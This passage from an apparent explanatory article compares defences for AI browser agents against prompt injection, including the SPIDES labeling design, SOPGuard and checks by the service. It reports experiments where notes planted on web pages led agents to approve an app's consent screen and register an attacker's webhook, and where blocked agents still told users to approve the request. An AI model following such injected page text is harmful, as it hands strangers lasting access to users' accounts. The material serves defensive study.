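Zverev and colleagues therefore designed SPIDES to track whether the website marks each part of a page as trusted and who may read that part. The user lists the sites they trust, and those sites add these labels to their pages. A shop would mark a customer review as untrusted and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. SPIDES treats everything on unlisted sites as untrusted and public.

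At first, the agent sees only a placeholder where the review or the card number should be. It can pass the hidden text to a second model that has no tools, for example to have it summarized. The summary also stays hidden. The agent can also ask to see the text itself, but if it reads the review, SPIDES marks everything the agent does from then on as possibly influenced by a stranger.

SPIDES then applies different rules to different actions:

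- **Clicking, opening pages and submitting forms on trusted sites:** allowed only if nothing untrusted could have influenced the action, because these actions may use the user's account.
- **Filling in a field without submitting it, or acting on an untrusted site:** allowed if nothing untrusted could have influenced the action, or if the receiving site may read the data.
- **Running code in the browser:** always blocked.

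To apply the second rule, SPIDES keeps a set of permitted readers for what the agent has seen, R_ctx, and another for any hidden data it is about to send, R_arg. A site *o* may receive the data if

*o* ∈ R_ctx ∩ R_arg,

meaning that it belongs to both sets. If an action breaks one of the first two rules, SPIDES asks the user.

In the profile attack, these rules let the agent type the recovery address into the profile, because the same site was allowed to read it. But the agent still had to click "Save changes", and SPIDES stopped that click because it would have used the account after an untrusted message had influenced the agent. Together, this block and the placeholders prevented the disclosure in all 25 runs.

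#### Results and assumptions

For a broader test, Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They used five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In 50 of the attacks, the researchers replaced the main model's response with the actions the attacker wanted if the injected instruction reached that model. The results therefore mostly show which of the attacker's actions each defence allows after a hijack, not how often hijacks happen.

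No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SOPGuard had a perfect score on its own tests, but those covered only data moving between sites. Of the 56 new attacks, 26 stayed within one origin, and 28 aimed at an unauthorised action instead of a leak.

SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks. With three of the models, its completion rate was about 5 to 11 percentage points lower than with no defence. With Claude Opus 5.5, it was about 9 points higher, partly because hiding credentials and similar content kept the provider's safety filters from blocking the task. SPIDES cost roughly twice as much per task, and it asked for 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

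The zero also depends on Zverev and colleagues' assumption of an ideal user who approves every safe request and refuses every unsafe one. A real user who sees two prompts per task may stop reading them. Websites would also have to label their pages, which is an even larger obstacle. The researchers compare this labeling to the accessibility information that many sites already provide, but if a shop forgot to mark its reviews as untrusted, its customers would be unprotected without knowing it.

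### How one sign-in can become several

A hijacked agent can also use one login to give someone else lasting access to the account. Many services have a consent screen that asks whether another company's app may use the account. Approving the request typically gives the app its own token, which still works after the agent signs out. If the account is a mailbox, the attacker could then use password resets to get into other accounts.

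*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether text on a web page could get an agent to press the approval button. The user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that the work was blocked until someone cleared an "access review" and advised choosing the default positive option. It linked to a consent screen on another site, where an app called Billing Export Helper requested access to the user's workspace.

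A second scenario used a webhook, a web address where a service automatically sends notices about an account. The user asked the agent to finish any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the guide included an instruction to register an outside address that would receive the account's billing events.

Without a defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 granted the access in all 53 runs with the consent screen and all 20 with the webhook. When a harmless note replaced the malicious one, no agent granted access in 92 runs. The consent screen displayed the word "privileged", and one version asked the reader to review the request first, but neither made any difference.

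These rates depend on the model and the wording. On an earlier version of the pages, GPT-5.4 approved the request in four of ten runs. It approved none of ten when the note was less direct and in small print. Neither model in the main tests is among the strongest available now. Hossen's test server never asked for a password again, as some real services would, and it recorded each approval without issuing a token.

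#### Instructions and a check by the service

Hossen first tried telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that web pages were untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise access. The agent still approved the request in seven of ten runs. On the earlier pages, which used terms such as "OAuth consent" and marked the note as untrusted in their code, the same instruction cut approvals to one in ten. A test with such obvious cues could make the instruction look much more effective than it is.

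The second defence let the service that owns the account decide which requests to allow. Before the agent started, the service received a list of what the user's task authorised, such as a named app and workspace or a particular webhook address, and it rejected every other request. The agents were fooled just as easily and sent the malicious request in all 70 runs, but the service refused it each time. The service accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user had asked for that access.

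The check works only if the service can identify when an agent is acting and can get the list from the user's side. Hossen's software for turning a task into the list recognised only two fixed forms of request, and a version that accepted everyday language would make mistakes. Users would also have to be more specific, because an instruction such as "complete any pending setup tasks" authorises no address.

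A refusal by the service doesn't always end the attack, either. In 49 of the 53 consent runs that the service blocked, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step. A user who trusted that answer might approve the review themselves.

The other designs would probably handle this attack differently. Trail of Bits' rule would keep the agent from following the note's link to another site. SOPGuard would probably fail to flag the consent click, because the click carries no text between sites, but it would prompt the user about the webhook address. SPIDES would prompt the user before either action if it had marked the note as untrusted.

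### Compared with no login at all

The table compares these designs with a browser that has no logins. The drawbacks listed for SOPGuard and SPIDES come from the tests above, and the share of tasks that a browser can't do without a login is the earlier estimate from Comet's records.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No login | A hijacked agent can't use any website account | No saved passwords or connected apps bring the accounts back | About half of the tasks people request |
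| Fresh profile with one login | Other accounts stay closed | The one account can't open others | A separate sign-in; that account remains exposed |
| Trail of Bits' origin rule | The agent can't carry data from one site to another | The browser records every origin the agent has read | Most tasks that involve several sites |
| Chrome's origin limits | In the full design, the agent stays away from unrelated sites | The gating function judges relevance correctly, and Google has switched the limits on | Some prompts and blocked pages |
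| SOPGuard | The agent types nothing from one site into another without approval | The model traces its sources correctly, and the user reads the prompts | About one prompt per five completed tasks |
| SPIDES | Untrusted text can't trigger account actions or leak private data without approval | Websites label their pages correctly, and the user refuses unsafe requests | Nearly two prompts per completed task, and with some models fewer completed tasks |
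| Check by the service | The agent can't grant access that the task didn't name | The service receives a correct list for each task | More precise requests |

Withholding the login gives the strongest guarantee because nobody has to judge whether a page is relevant, a sentence is trustworthy or a request is safe. SPIDES can't reliably detect whether the user is signed in to a site, because sessions can begin in several ways, so it treats every trusted site as if the user were signed in. As a result, it requires some approvals that a browser without logins would not need.

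For tasks that need an account, a fresh profile with one login is the only design in the table that a user can set up today without relying on a browser maker or a website. It suits the gas bill well. If the account is full of strangers' messages, a user who wants help with one message can paste it into a chat that has no access to the account. An injection in the message could still distort the answer, but it couldn't reach the rest of the inbox.
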